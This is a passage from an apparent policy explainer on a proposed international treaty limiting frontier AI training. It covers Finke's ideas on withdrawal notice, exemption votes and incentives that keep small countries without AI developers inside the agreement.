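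Finke recommends requiring four months' notice to withdraw from the agreement, so that members can respond in time if a country outside it starts to catch up. The figure is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. But a leading power that already had the chips could give notice after losing a vote and begin training the day the notice expired. A longer period would give the other members more time to change its mind, but Finke warns that a country that finds it too hard to leave may violate the agreement instead.

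Some arms treaties allow withdrawal only if a country cites extraordinary events that threaten its interests. An AI treaty could state that a refused exemption is not such an event. This would make leaving more embarrassing, though the country would still decide for itself whether its reasons qualified. Finke expects members to comply mainly to protect their reputations if they cannot shut down one another's chips.

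The condition also gives applicants a reason to exaggerate how ready they are to leave, or to build data centres that make the threat credible, if the council grants more to countries that might leave. The other members could resist by settling the criteria for exemptions before anyone applied, but they would still be tempted to make an exception for a country they needed to keep.

### Countries without developers can leave too

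The same condition applies to countries with no frontier developer. They would gain from everyone else's restraint whether or not they joined the moratorium, and a company might pay one of them well to host a forbidden training run. Similarly, before The Metals Company applied to the United States, it held seabed exploration rights through subsidiaries that Nauru and Tonga sponsored. Neither country could have mined the deep ocean alone, but sponsorship by either could give a foreign company the legal standing it needed.

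Even a small country could undermine a limit on AI training, because it would need only electricity, a building and imported chips. The If Anyone Builds It draft would deny large chip clusters to non-members to prevent this. That would give a country that wanted its own data centre a reason to join, but a country with no such plans would lose little by staying out. It might want something else in return for joining, such as cheap access to models trained under exemptions, or money for its own AI experts. The Multilateral Fund offered this kind of incentive in the ozone treaty.

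Such payments differ from buying votes if every qualifying member receives them however it votes. The treaty could fix them in advance and have the secretariat distribute them, so an applicant could not withhold them after a refusal. The treaty could not stop a government from privately offering extra aid. The studies of the Security Council and the whaling commission detected such aid only from patterns over many years.

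A vote may also help make membership worthwhile to these countries. Without a say over exemptions or a share in the benefits, they would give up the chance to host AI training while the leading powers approved each other's runs. One of them might then leave and let a company build a large data centre. Finke considers a non-member's chance to overtake the members a likely legal ground for ending or leaving the treaty, so one small country's exit could give the United States and China a reason to follow.
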